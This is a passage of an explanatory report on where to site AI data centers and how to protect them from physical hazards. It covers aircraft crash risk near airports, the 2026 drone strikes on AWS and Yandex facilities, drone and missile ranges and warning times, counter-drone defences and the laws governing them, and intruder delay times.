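Moving the example site away from the airport altogether would cut its total risk by four-fifths, from about 5×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁵, leaving the risk from other flights. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, for example, the *Assessment of Aircraft Crash Frequency for the Hanford site* found that nearby airports contributed little to the risk for a group of waste tanks, but other flights still brought the total to 7.1×10⁻⁶ a year.

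The example is 40 times the level at which the Energy Department calls for further analysis, but that doesn't make the site unacceptable, because the department wrote the method for facilities where a crash could release radioactive or toxic material. A crash into a data center could kill its staff and destroy expensive equipment, but it would not contaminate a town. The calculation also leaves out deliberate crashes, because an attacker chooses where to crash.

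### Fixed distances or a calculation

A fixed distance doesn't account for how busy an airport is or what flies there. The Energy Department's crash rates for light aircraft add up to 3.1×10⁻⁵ for a takeoff and a landing, about 66 times the airliner rate. A small airfield with 5,000 such flights a year, or about 14 a day, would have an expected 0.155 crashes a year, nearly twice as many as the example airport with its 200,000 airline flights. A light aircraft does much less damage than an airliner, but it could still wreck a row of transformers or cooling units.

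Strict distance rules can also exclude a site that is better in other respects. Area Development's *Determining Facility Requirements for Mission-Critical Data Centers* (2013) argues that no location is perfect, and that a company should decide which flaws rule a site out and which it can fix at a reasonable cost. By that reasoning, a site 2 miles from a runway might be better than one 10 miles away that floods.

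The case for fixed distances is that anyone can check them on a map, while a calculation leaves room for error and wishful thinking. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that some contractors had greatly reduced the target area without adequate justification, which brought the calculated risk below the level that requires further analysis. It also said that the risks of separate buildings should be added. Two buildings that each have a risk of 5×10⁻⁷ a year reach that level together, even though each would pass on its own.

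Calculations also go out of date. One contractor was still using an analysis from 1999 although activity at the nearby airport had risen by 50 percent. The Board recommended repeating the analysis at least every ten years. An AI campus would need to repeat its own analysis too, since its owner usually can't stop an airport from adding flights or a chemical company from building next door.

The Energy Department's own data is old. Its page for *Accident Analysis for Aircraft Crash Into Hazardous Facilities* (2006) lists the 2006 reaffirmation of the 1996 standard as the current version. *Overview of Potential Improvements to DOE-STD-3014*, by EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, concludes that newer statistics would affect all four factors in the formula.

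Walker (2026), in *Updated Commercial Aviation Non-Airport Crash Density Values*, counted three fatal crashes of airliners en route in about 476 million operations over the contiguous United States from 2000 to 2019. The resulting crash densities are less than a tenth of the old ones. With only three crashes, the estimate is very uncertain, and the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is 14 times the lower end. The update does not cover takeoffs and landings, which matter most near an airport.

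An owner can reasonably use the 3-mile distance to decide whether to calculate the risk. If a site is farther away than that, the owner can focus mostly on other hazards after checking for busy small airfields and military flying. If it is closer, the owner should calculate the risk using current traffic and a forecast for the life of the campus, then compare it with the other drawbacks of the available sites.

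### Why so many data centers are near Dulles airport

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, many of them in and around Ashburn, a few miles north of Washington Dulles International Airport. Some are less than 3 miles from a runway, which Uptime would grade as higher risk.

Operators seldom explain such choices in public, and STRUCTURE magazine reports that everyone involved in a data center project signs a non-disclosure agreement early on. But the area's attractions are well known. It became a hub for internet traffic in the 1990s, and each new network or data center gave others a reason to connect there. According to DrPeering, the most desirable land for data centers is near the points where fibre routes meet. Aircraft noise makes land near an airport less suitable for housing, which leaves more of it for industrial buildings.

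An operator gets these benefits every day, while a crash into any particular building is very unlikely. By avoiding the airport in the example, an operator would give up a good network location to prevent a crash expected once in 25,000 years. The network is a weaker reason to build near an airport for AI training, which doesn't need to be close to users. Power may matter more, and ASHRAE puts it first in its recommended practices for choosing a site.

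The risk is higher for the cluster as a whole. If 100 sites each had the example's risk, an aircraft would hit one of them about once every 250 years. A single operator has little reason to count the risk to its neighbours, but a government or a large customer with services in many of the buildings might have reason to.

Cisco Press doubts that turning a data center under a flight path into a bunker would be worth the cost. It suggests splitting the servers between two smaller rooms in separate places, even two buildings on the same property. One crash is then unlikely to destroy both. But buildings next to the same airport or chemical plant could still fall within the same evacuation area.

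## What happened when data centers were attacked from the air in 2026?

Drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 and three Yandex data centers in Russia in October. The drones reached these sites even though they were roughly 150 to 600 kilometres from the attacker's territory. Both companies could move work to other sites after losing one data center, but services failed on a much larger scale once they lost more. Russian strikes also damaged at least six data centers in Ukraine in September.

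### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had two regions (its term for groups of data centers) in the Gulf. One was in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and had three availability zones, and the other was in Bahrain.

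The first zone failed in the UAE on 1 March. AWS (2026) recorded in its public status log that objects struck the data center at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. The fire brigade cut power to the building, including its generators, while it fought the fire. The other two UAE zones kept running, and AWS said that customers who had spread their applications over several zones were unaffected.

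About 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March, AWS began reporting faults at a second UAE zone and at one in Bahrain, within minutes of each other. It has not said when the second UAE strike happened. Nearly 36 hours after its first notice of trouble, the company named drones as the cause. It said drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, had damaged it.

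The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut off their power, and water used to fight the fires further damaged some of them. AWS also had to repair cooling systems. Early in the disruption, AWS listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 more as affected, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. The National (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on these services. The list for the UAE later included Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build them.

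AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from several hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March. On 30 April, it said restoring normal operations in the two regions would take several months. A second Bahrain zone had failed in April, which made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. AWS attributes the damage in Bahrain to the conflict, but has not said whether another drone caused the April failure.

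On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in the UAE zone where the fire broke out on 1 March. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally in March. Most customers had already restarted in other regions from backups or copies. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. It has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

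Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The claim alone is weak evidence that Iran chose the sites, because an attacker can present a stray hit as a planned one. The direct hits on two separate Amazon data centers are better evidence, because Iran was unlikely to hit both by accident, even though it was firing at many places in the Gulf. The Bahrain strike is harder to interpret, because the drone may have missed the data center or been aimed at something else nearby.

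### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September, claiming that they supported Ukraine's armed forces. According to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026), the strikes had damaged at least six by the end of the month. These included facilities run by MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina, and some had to shut down completely. The strikes also hit infrastructure belonging to the large telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Ukrainian officials said that an attack on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

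Antoniuk doesn't give repair times or say which equipment failed, so these strikes can't be compared in detail with the other two cases. Ukrainian officials said they were responding by moving equipment underground, data to the cloud and some infrastructure abroad.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company, and its businesses include a search engine, taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud service that had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026.

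| Date | Site | Reported damage | AI supercomputers on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, south-east of Moscow | Fire, complete shutdown | 2 |
| 9 October | Kaluga, south-west of Moscow | Several modules disabled | 0 |
| Night of 10–11 October | Vladimir, east of Moscow | Complete shutdown | 1 |

The first data center hit, at Sasovo, is inside a machine-tool plant that Britain sanctioned in 2024 for its links to Russia's defence sector. On the day of the strike, Antoniuk could not establish whether the drones were meant for the plant, the data center or both. President Volodymyr Zelensky then acknowledged attacks on Russian data centers and described them as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, as quoted by Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. The plant may still have made Sasovo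 a more attractive target. Owners who check a site's neighbours for hazards such as chemical tanks and runways should probably also check whether those neighbours are likely military targets.

After the first strike, Yandex said it had moved the site's work to its other data centers, with some restrictions. NetBlocks, which monitors internet traffic, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal. After the third strike, the company put its cloud into emergency mode and warned that "the remaining infrastructure is unstable".

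People across Russia couldn't order taxis or food, read their email or use the Alice voice assistant. Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also couldn't order taxis or food. Some Yandex Pay users said they couldn't access their money. The outages also affected companies that rented computing from Yandex, including major banks and retailers, according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* by Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet. Meduza also cited reports of problems at Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes.

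Yandex uses its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, to train AI models, among other things. Together they can perform about 50 million billion calculations a second, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). By 12 October the company had not said whether the drones had damaged them. All three were in the two data centers that shut down completely, so they can't have been running immediately after the strikes, and any training run on them would have stopped.

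The supercomputers shared sites with equipment that ran everyday services, so the same strikes affected both. The sites were small compared with AI campuses, with a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the power capacity for computing that Epoch AI estimates at New Carlisle alone.

### How long Yandex took to recover

Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Recovering the data took longer. On 28 October, users of Yandex Disk, its file storage service, could access 96 percent of their data, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). By 2 December they could access 99.99 percent, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление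 после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

Cloud customers did slightly worse. Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of their data and said the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported the statement on 10 November. AWS has not published a comparable percentage, so the two companies' losses can't be compared.

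These figures measure access to services and data, which a company can restore on machines elsewhere while the damaged halls stay offline. Replacing the hardware was expected to take longer. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, which would mean April 2027. The Insider reported that other market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy servers in large numbers before the end of 2026. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that in November, Yandex was spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in the Russian regions and had switched on backups by default.

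An AI company might find this kind of recovery harder. Yandex could restart a mail service on ordinary servers at another site, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, and few companies keep that many idle.

### How much did distance help?

The table gives straight-line distances, rounded to 50 kilometres, from each place to the nearest mainland coast or internationally recognised border of the attacking country. AWS does not publish the addresses of its data centers, so the UAE distances are for the country's two largest cities. The launch points are not public, but if the drones took off from the attacker's own territory, they flew at least these distances and possibly much further.

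| Place | Attacker | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Iran | 150 km |
| Abu Dhabi | Iran | 250 km |
| Manama, Bahrain | Iran | 200 km |
| Kyiv | Russia | 200 km |
| Kaluga | Ukraine | 300 km |
| Sasovo | Ukraine | 550 km |
| Vladimir | Ukraine | 600 km |

The data centers farther from Ukraine did not suffer lighter damage. The one in Kaluga is about half as far from Ukraine as the one in Vladimir, but it lost several modules while the Vladimir site shut down completely. Two Yandex data centers just outside Moscow had not been attacked by 12 October, although Moscow is closer to Ukraine than Sasovo or Vladimir. Stronger air defences around the capital or Ukraine's choice of targets could explain this.

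Range probably doesn't explain the timing either. Ukraine had already spent months striking infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, but it first targeted their data centers in October, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). The strikes came about two weeks after Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. If Zelensky's explanation is right, the Yandex sites had been within reach for some time and became targets because of what Russia did elsewhere. A company choosing land can't control that kind of decision.

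In Bahrain, the drone did not hit the data center directly. A wider strip of empty land around the building might have reduced the blast damage if the drone came down outside the fence, but AWS has not said how far away it landed. Extra land would not have helped against the direct hits in the UAE.

### Did spare sites keep services running?

AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the loss of a whole availability zone. When the first UAE zone lost power, S3 kept working normally, although customers had trouble managing network addresses across the region for most of a day. After the second zone failed, attempts to store or retrieve data often failed. The third zone's existing servers kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones anywhere in the region. AWS later said that damage across several zones in Bahrain had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

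Yandex had prepared for a similar loss by regularly shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the others, according to BBC News Russian, cited by Meduza. In October it lost two completely and part of a third. After the strikes, Yandex changed its user agreement to exclude liability for drone attacks, which Meduza takes as a sign that the company had not anticipated them. The drills are better evidence of how Yandex had prepared, because little can be inferred from a gap in a contract about how engineers designed the system.

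If six data centers of equal size share the work equally and one fails, each of the other five has to take on 20 percent more. If two fail, the remaining four each have to take on 50 percent more, and if three fail, the load on each remaining site doubles. Preparing for two failures therefore takes two and a half times as much spare capacity per site as preparing for one. That is expensive for an ordinary cloud company, and more so for the owner of AI chips, who would have to leave some of the industry's most expensive equipment idle.

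Planning for one loss at a time makes sense for accidents, because a fire or a broken transformer in one data center doesn't make the same fault more likely in another, if the two are far enough apart and don't share equipment. But an enemy who has hit one data center may well try another, and in both cases the following strike came within about a day. Spare sites in the same country were also within range of the same drones.

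Even so, the spare zones in Bahrain gave customers time. After the March strike, AWS began advising them to move, and most had done so before the second zone failed in April. It suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Yandex told its customers to arrange backup capacity with Russian competitors, some of whose data centers were also in or around Moscow. That backup would protect customers if Ukraine attacked only Yandex, but less so if it attacked Russian data centers generally.

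### Which equipment failed

Power loss is the best-documented failure in the Gulf attacks. After the first UAE strike, the fire brigade switched off the mains supply and the generators, so backup power was unavailable even if the generators were intact. Several hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power. As in the Nashville bombing, a data hall that survived the explosion would still have lost power.

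Water is a particular problem for computer equipment. Firefighters have little choice about using it on a large fire, but an owner can limit its spread, for example by dividing a hall into compartments with their own drainage. AWS does not say how much of its data loss was due to fire, blast or water.

Yandex has published less about the causes. It blamed "critical damage to equipment" for the data it couldn't recover, so the strikes must have destroyed or badly damaged some of the storage. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) quotes the company as saying that several modules at Kaluga were out of action, which implies that others survived. Dividing the site into modules may have contained the damage, or the drones may have hit only part of the site.

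Neither company has said whether drones struck the cooling units, transformers or generators outside the halls. Kommersant's sources say some Russian operators are adding protection around their outdoor equipment, so they seem to consider it vulnerable. Whether this equipment was hit matters a lot for AI campuses, which have far more cooling equipment outdoors than older data centers.

### What so few attacks leave open

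Nobody outside the armed forces involved knows how many drones it took to hit these sites. Russia's Defence Ministry said it intercepted drones over several regions, including Ryazan, on the night of the Sasovo strike, but did not say how many were heading for the data center. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate the chance that a single drone gets through or how much air defences help.

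The chance that a data center within range will be attacked is just as uncertain. The news covered the sites that drones hit, but a proper estimate would also need to count all the data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine that came through the year undamaged, and allow for near misses that owners may not have reported. All of these attacks took place during wars, so they provide very little evidence about the risk to a campus in a country at peace.

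It is also unclear from these attacks how a gigawatt campus would cope, because the Yandex and AWS sites are too small or too poorly documented. Depending on its layout, a gigawatt campus might keep working after losing one of many buildings, or a single hit on a shared substation might stop all of them.

There is also no good evidence that the attackers were targeting AI. The Revolutionary Guard cited Amazon's support for the US military as its reason, and Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as retaliation. Ukraine hit three of the six Yandex data centers, including both that held supercomputers, but a random choice of three would include both one time in five.

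## Can distance protect a site from drones and missiles?

Distance fully protects a site only from weapons that can't reach it. Against other weapons, it gives defenders more time to respond. One-way attack drones, which carry explosives and explode on impact, can have a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, and many countries aren't that big. Clear land around a campus adds only seconds to that time, and distance from a hostile state doesn't help if someone launches a small drone from a nearby field.

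### Which weapons can reach a site

Published ranges are often estimates and vary between models, but range differs greatly between types of weapon. A cruise missile flies under engine power like an aircraft, while a ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs high and then falls towards its target.

| Weapon | Typical range | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small battery-powered drone | Up to about 20 km | 70 km/h |
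| One-way attack drone | 1,000 to 2,500 km | 180 km/h |
| Cruise missile | 300 to 2,500 km | 900 km/h |
| Short-range ballistic missile | Up to 1,000 km | More than 5,000 km/h |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | More than 5,500 km | More than 20,000 km/h |

Nowhere in the United Arab Emirates is more than about 450 kilometres from Iran, so Amazon could not have put its data centers out of Iran's range by building elsewhere in the country. In Britain, no site is more than about 113 kilometres from the sea, where a ship or submarine could launch a missile. The point in North America farthest from any coast, in South Dakota, is about 1,650 kilometres inland, which is beyond the range of some cruise missiles but not others.

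Even so, a large country offers some safety. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that locations inside the United States or China give "a degree of protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Few states have weapons that could reach the American interior from their own territory, and using one would mean war with a nuclear power. Part of the protection therefore comes from deterrence, which also protects a campus near the coast.

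Weapon ranges also grow during the life of a campus. In 2023, some Russian companies were considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Ural Mountains (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). In August 2026, Ukrainian drones struck a petrochemical complex about 800 miles (1,300 kilometres) from Ukraine (Stein, 2026, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*). The western foothills of the Urals are about that far from Ukraine, so a site just beyond the mountains would now be only slightly farther away than drones have already struck.

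### How much warning distance gives

The warning time is the distance at which defenders detect a weapon, divided by its speed:

t = d / v

If defenders detect a drone when it is 50 kilometres away and flying at 180 km/h, they have about 17 minutes before it arrives. With a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h, they have 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Detection at 200 kilometres would give them about 67 minutes for the drone and 13 minutes for the missile. Satellites can spot a ballistic missile at launch, but its whole flight takes only about 8 minutes over 1,000 kilometres and about half an hour between continents.

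Distance from the border limits how much warning a site can get. At 180 km/h, a drone takes 50 minutes to cover the 150 kilometres from Iran to Dubai, and about three hours to cover the 550 kilometres from Ukraine to Sasovo, where Yandex lost its first data center despite the longer flight time. Warning time helps only if someone tracks the drone and can stop it.

A campus can't reliably detect drones 50 kilometres away with its own equipment. The curve of the Earth hides distant low-flying aircraft, and a sensor on a 20-metre mast has a horizon of only about 18 kilometres for objects at ground level. For longer warning, the owner needs an agreement with the armed forces or with whoever runs a chain of sensors.

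With 17 minutes' warning, staff can take shelter, shut fuel valves and alert the fire brigade. They can't move the chips, but they might save a training run by copying its saved state to another site. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter, that state would be 14 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second connection could send in just under five minutes. An owner who routinely makes such copies wouldn't need the warning to save the run, so the time is more useful for protecting staff and preparing air defences than for saving data.

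Setback adds very little time to respond to an approaching drone. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses 100 metres in 5 seconds. A kilometre of clear land on every side would give 50 seconds but expand the site of a campus 1,000 metres square from 100 hectares to 900. Setback is more useful when a drone misses or air defences shoot it down, because the drone is then more likely to crash or explode on empty ground.

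### Drones launched from nearby

How well distance protects a site depends on where the attacker can launch, which may be far from the attacker's own country. In 2025, according to Stein, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in commercial trucks and struck air bases thousands of miles from the border. Locating those bases in any other region would not have put them out of range.

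The attacker may not be a state. Stein also describes how, in 2024, the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who planned to attack a substation with a drone carrying explosives. In 2020, a drone apparently modified to damage electrical equipment crashed near a Pennsylvania substation, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*.

An owner would need to control about 1,250 square kilometres, roughly the area of Los Angeles, to keep every launch point 20 kilometres away. It makes more sense to protect the equipment itself and rely on the police to catch plots early. A screen or a concrete wall has a better chance against a small drone than against a one-way attack drone, which carries far more explosive.

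Against air attack, metres of setback mainly reduce the damage from near misses. Kilometres of distance give a minute or two of warning of a small drone, if sensors cover the ground in between. Hundreds of kilometres can put a site out of range of some short-range missiles and give air defences time to engage slow drones, but only a few very large countries have enough territory to put a site out of range of most one-way attack drones.

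### Defences when distance isn't enough

**Detection.** Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can find drones, and owners often combine them because each has weaknesses. A small drone can look like a bird on radar, cameras work poorly in fog, and a radio receiver can't find a drone that isn't transmitting. Detection alone doesn't stop a drone, but it can give people time to move away from windows and help the police find the pilot.

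An interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, while an attack drone often costs less than $50,000, according to Stein. Firing one at a drone is still worthwhile to protect a campus worth tens of billions of dollars. Supply is the harder problem because an attacker can afford to send more drones than the defenders have missiles.

Cheaper interceptors are arriving. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes an American start-up that wants to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers at data centers. One model would chase slow, low-flying drones, and a jet-powered model would chase faster targets. The company planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026. The announcement gave no prices, and without test results it is too early to judge how well the interceptors work.

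**Nets and screens.** Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, and in August it reportedly began putting up frames for netting around electrical equipment in Moscow. The oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to Antoniuk.

A net 3 or 4 metres from a transformer could stop a drone and still leave the transformer full of holes, partly because the explosion would be so close. Some one-way attack drones carry about 50 kilograms of explosive. For a charge equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT, the US Department of Defense's minimum scaled distance works out to 4.4 metres, even for a heavily strengthened building. Moving the net farther out helps, but requires a larger, more expensive frame.

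**Protected outdoor equipment.** Ukraine uses several levels of protection for large transformers. Wire cages filled with stone stop fragments, and reinforced concrete shelters can withstand some drones. Stopping missiles requires much heavier structures, which cost far more and take longer to build. An AI campus could protect its transformers and pumps the same way, but its cooling units would be harder to enclose because they may cover hectares and need free airflow. Spare cooling units in another part of the site may be a better use of the money.

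**Thicker roofs.** A concrete roof slab half a metre thick weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square metre, or 48,000 tonnes over a building 200 metres square. The owner therefore has to decide whether to include it before the engineers design the columns and foundations. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic metre installed, the slab would cost $20 million. Slabs for ten such buildings would cost $200 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of a $30 billion campus, although the stronger frames would add to that. Half a metre is only an example, since the right thickness depends on the design basis threat, and a roof that stops a drone may not stop a missile.

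**Underground halls.** Rock overhead protects a data center much better than any practical roof. The internet company Bahnhof runs a data center in Stockholm in a former nuclear shelter beneath about 30 metres of granite. Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway uses an old mine and cools its equipment with water from a fjord. An underground site still has to bring in power and remove heat, and a gigawatt campus would need either a large cooling plant on the surface or a great deal of cold water nearby. Both sites are much smaller than that, so their costs would be a poor guide. Excavation would also be hard to fit into the two years or less that the largest campuses now take to build.

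### Who may stop a drone over an American data center?

In the United States, only certain government agencies may lawfully bring down a drone over a private site. The owner generally can't, even if the drone is directly over the computer halls.

Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so until recently it was illegal for almost anyone to interfere with one, according to Facilities Dive. From 2018, only four federal agencies had powers to counter drones, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense in the US*. Jamming a drone's radio link is a separate legal problem because Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

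The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended those powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The rule that implements it took effect on 1 July 2026. *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the rule's two levels of certification. Officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their pilots, but they need in-person training at an FBI center in Alabama to disable or seize a drone. Officers with only the lower certification may not stop a drone even in an emergency.

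The police must also notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation to stop drones and submit a plan at least 7 days before it. These deadlines suit scheduled events, such as football matches, better than a surprise attack on a data center.

By July, staff from only 46 agencies had completed the training, according to Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, so that is roughly one in 400. The Chamber wants the government to open more training sites. In November, the Department of Transportation announced a joint federal process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone equipment (Newsweek, *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats*, 2026), but the process doesn't give site owners any new powers.

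Permission to use jammers is also unsettled. On 2 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised trained agencies to use approved systems for 180 days, which would end in late December if counted from that date. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider. It argues that the commission can't exempt local police from Section 333 when Congress chose not to, and that jammers could disrupt ordinary phone calls.

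A proposed federal rule could give data centers some legal protection from drones. In May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply directly for drone restrictions over their sites. They now need a government sponsor, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). The restrictions would generally reach up to 400 feet (122 metres) and last up to five years before renewal. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors in the proposal, but each applicant would have to show that losing its site would do serious regional or national harm.

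FAA's *Designation* (2026) states that a restriction would not authorise an owner to detect, seize or destroy a drone. An attacker would ignore the restriction, so its main benefit is that law-abiding pilots would stay away and guards could treat the remaining drones as suspicious.

A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would go further by letting trained staff at certain high-risk private sites stop drones that pose a credible threat. It would also authorise $250 million over five years for equipment. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill guarantees coverage for nuclear plants and key parts of the electricity grid, but a data center would qualify only if the Department of Homeland Security designated it. Split evenly among the more than 9,000 sites in the FAA's cost scenario for its no-fly rule, the money would come to less than $28,000 per site.

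Private owners lack clear legal authority even to detect and track drones on their own, according to the text of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act*. Cameras and microphones carry the least legal risk. Using equipment that reads a drone's radio signals may break wiretapping laws, so an owner needs legal advice before installing it.

Most operators are therefore left to watch for drones and call the police, who may not have the training to stop them. Nets, screens and roofs don't raise the same legal problem, because they don't interfere with a drone's controls or shoot it down. This makes them more attractive in the United States, despite their limits.

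The law may change soon. The Attorney General and the Department of Homeland Security must report to Congress a year after the SAFER SKIES Act became law, according to *Airport Alert* from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE). Among other things, they must address how to extend powers to infrastructure owners if police can't fully protect them. European governments are considering a similar step, C4ISRNet reported in October in *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

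### Russia's August 2026 decree

Russia has put more of the responsibility for protecting infrastructure on owners. On 24 August, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones, or if its owners fail to restore it after damage (Cole, 2026, *Putin issues data center order after Ukrainian drone attacks*).

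The decree covers sectors such as energy, telecommunications and transport. Russian media reported that it was also affecting data centers, especially those serving government agencies, banks and large service providers. Antoniuk reported that some operators were already adding outdoor protection, and that Nikita Tsaplin, chief executive of the hosting company RUVDS, expected a "significant increase in capital expenditures" and, eventually, higher prices for customers.

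Those reports appeared about a month before the Yandex strikes, so owners had too little time for major construction and the strikes are a poor test of the decree. The decree's weakness is that it holds owners responsible for a threat they can only partly control. The owner of a data center near Moscow can put up nets but can't run a regional air defence network.

On 7 December, Putin extended the decree to data centers that fail to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for services the government designates. According to Cole, owners would keep their property but lose the right to manage it, with no time limit. Cole also says the state doesn't plan to pay for the reserved capacity. The change prepares for the loss of a data center rather than protecting it from drones, which suggests that the government doesn't expect physical defences to be enough.

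### Should owners spread out, or should the state defend them?

Stein, an investor, argues that large, concentrated sites have become a liability. They are cheaper to build and run than several smaller sites, but the usual calculation leaves out the cost of an attack. If owners included that cost, the smaller sites might be cheaper over their lifetime.

The argument depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a strike would cost an owner $3 billion in repairs and lost work, and $200 million of extra protection would prevent all of it. The protection pays for itself if the chance of a strike over the life of the campus is above about 7 percent. A chance that high seems plausible in the Gulf after the events of 2026. Nobody has a good estimate for a campus in the middle of the United States, and Stein's examples of long-range strikes all come from wars elsewhere.

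Spreading computing across several sites also makes active defence more expensive. One air defence unit can cover a large campus, but five small campuses far apart need five units. Spreading out is therefore most attractive to owners who don't expect anyone to defend their sites.

Others put the main responsibility on the state. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that technology companies "do not have their own armies or air defenses" and that data centers can't move. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Bloomberg Government, says a data center can do little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, recommends that governments treat data centers as national defense assets.

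State air defence has limits too. Newsweek cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allies that damaged structures at 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment. Many of those sites presumably had better defences than any company could buy. Governments must also protect cities, power stations and their own forces, so a private AI campus may be a low priority. Balents (2026) argues that the military can't secure data centers alone.

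The case for relying on the state for defence is strongest for missiles and long-range drones, because stopping them takes radar networks and weapons that private owners can't lawfully operate. It is weaker for a small drone launched from a nearby field, which may arrive before any outside help. An owner can do more about that threat by protecting the transformers and storing spare cooling equipment far enough from the main equipment that one explosion wouldn't destroy both. Before buying land within range of a hostile state, the owner should ask the government whether its air defences would cover the site, and treat a vague answer as a no.

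## Does a remote site resist intruders and spies better than one near a city?

Barriers stop a break-in only if, once the intruder is detected, they delay him for longer than guards or police take to arrive. A remote site has room for barriers that cause more delay, but outside help takes longer to arrive, so the site usually resists intruders better only if the owner keeps armed guards there. Distance also makes it harder for spies to watch the site or pick up stray radio signals, but it does almost nothing to prevent spying by employees, contractors or hackers.

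### Delay has to outlast the response

An older US military manual on electronic security, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives sample times for a break-in at a fenced building:

| Step | Sample time |
|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Cross open ground | 10 feet (3 metres) per second |
| Break through an outer door, window or wall | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Break through a hardened inner door | 2 to 4 minutes |
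| Work inside the room | 3 minutes |

According to *UFC 4-021-02NF*, guards have to arrive before the intruder can do damage. The manual's total for the intruder is 8 minutes 39 seconds. Using the middle of each range, this includes one minute to cross about 183 metres of open ground and 7 minutes 39 seconds for everything else.

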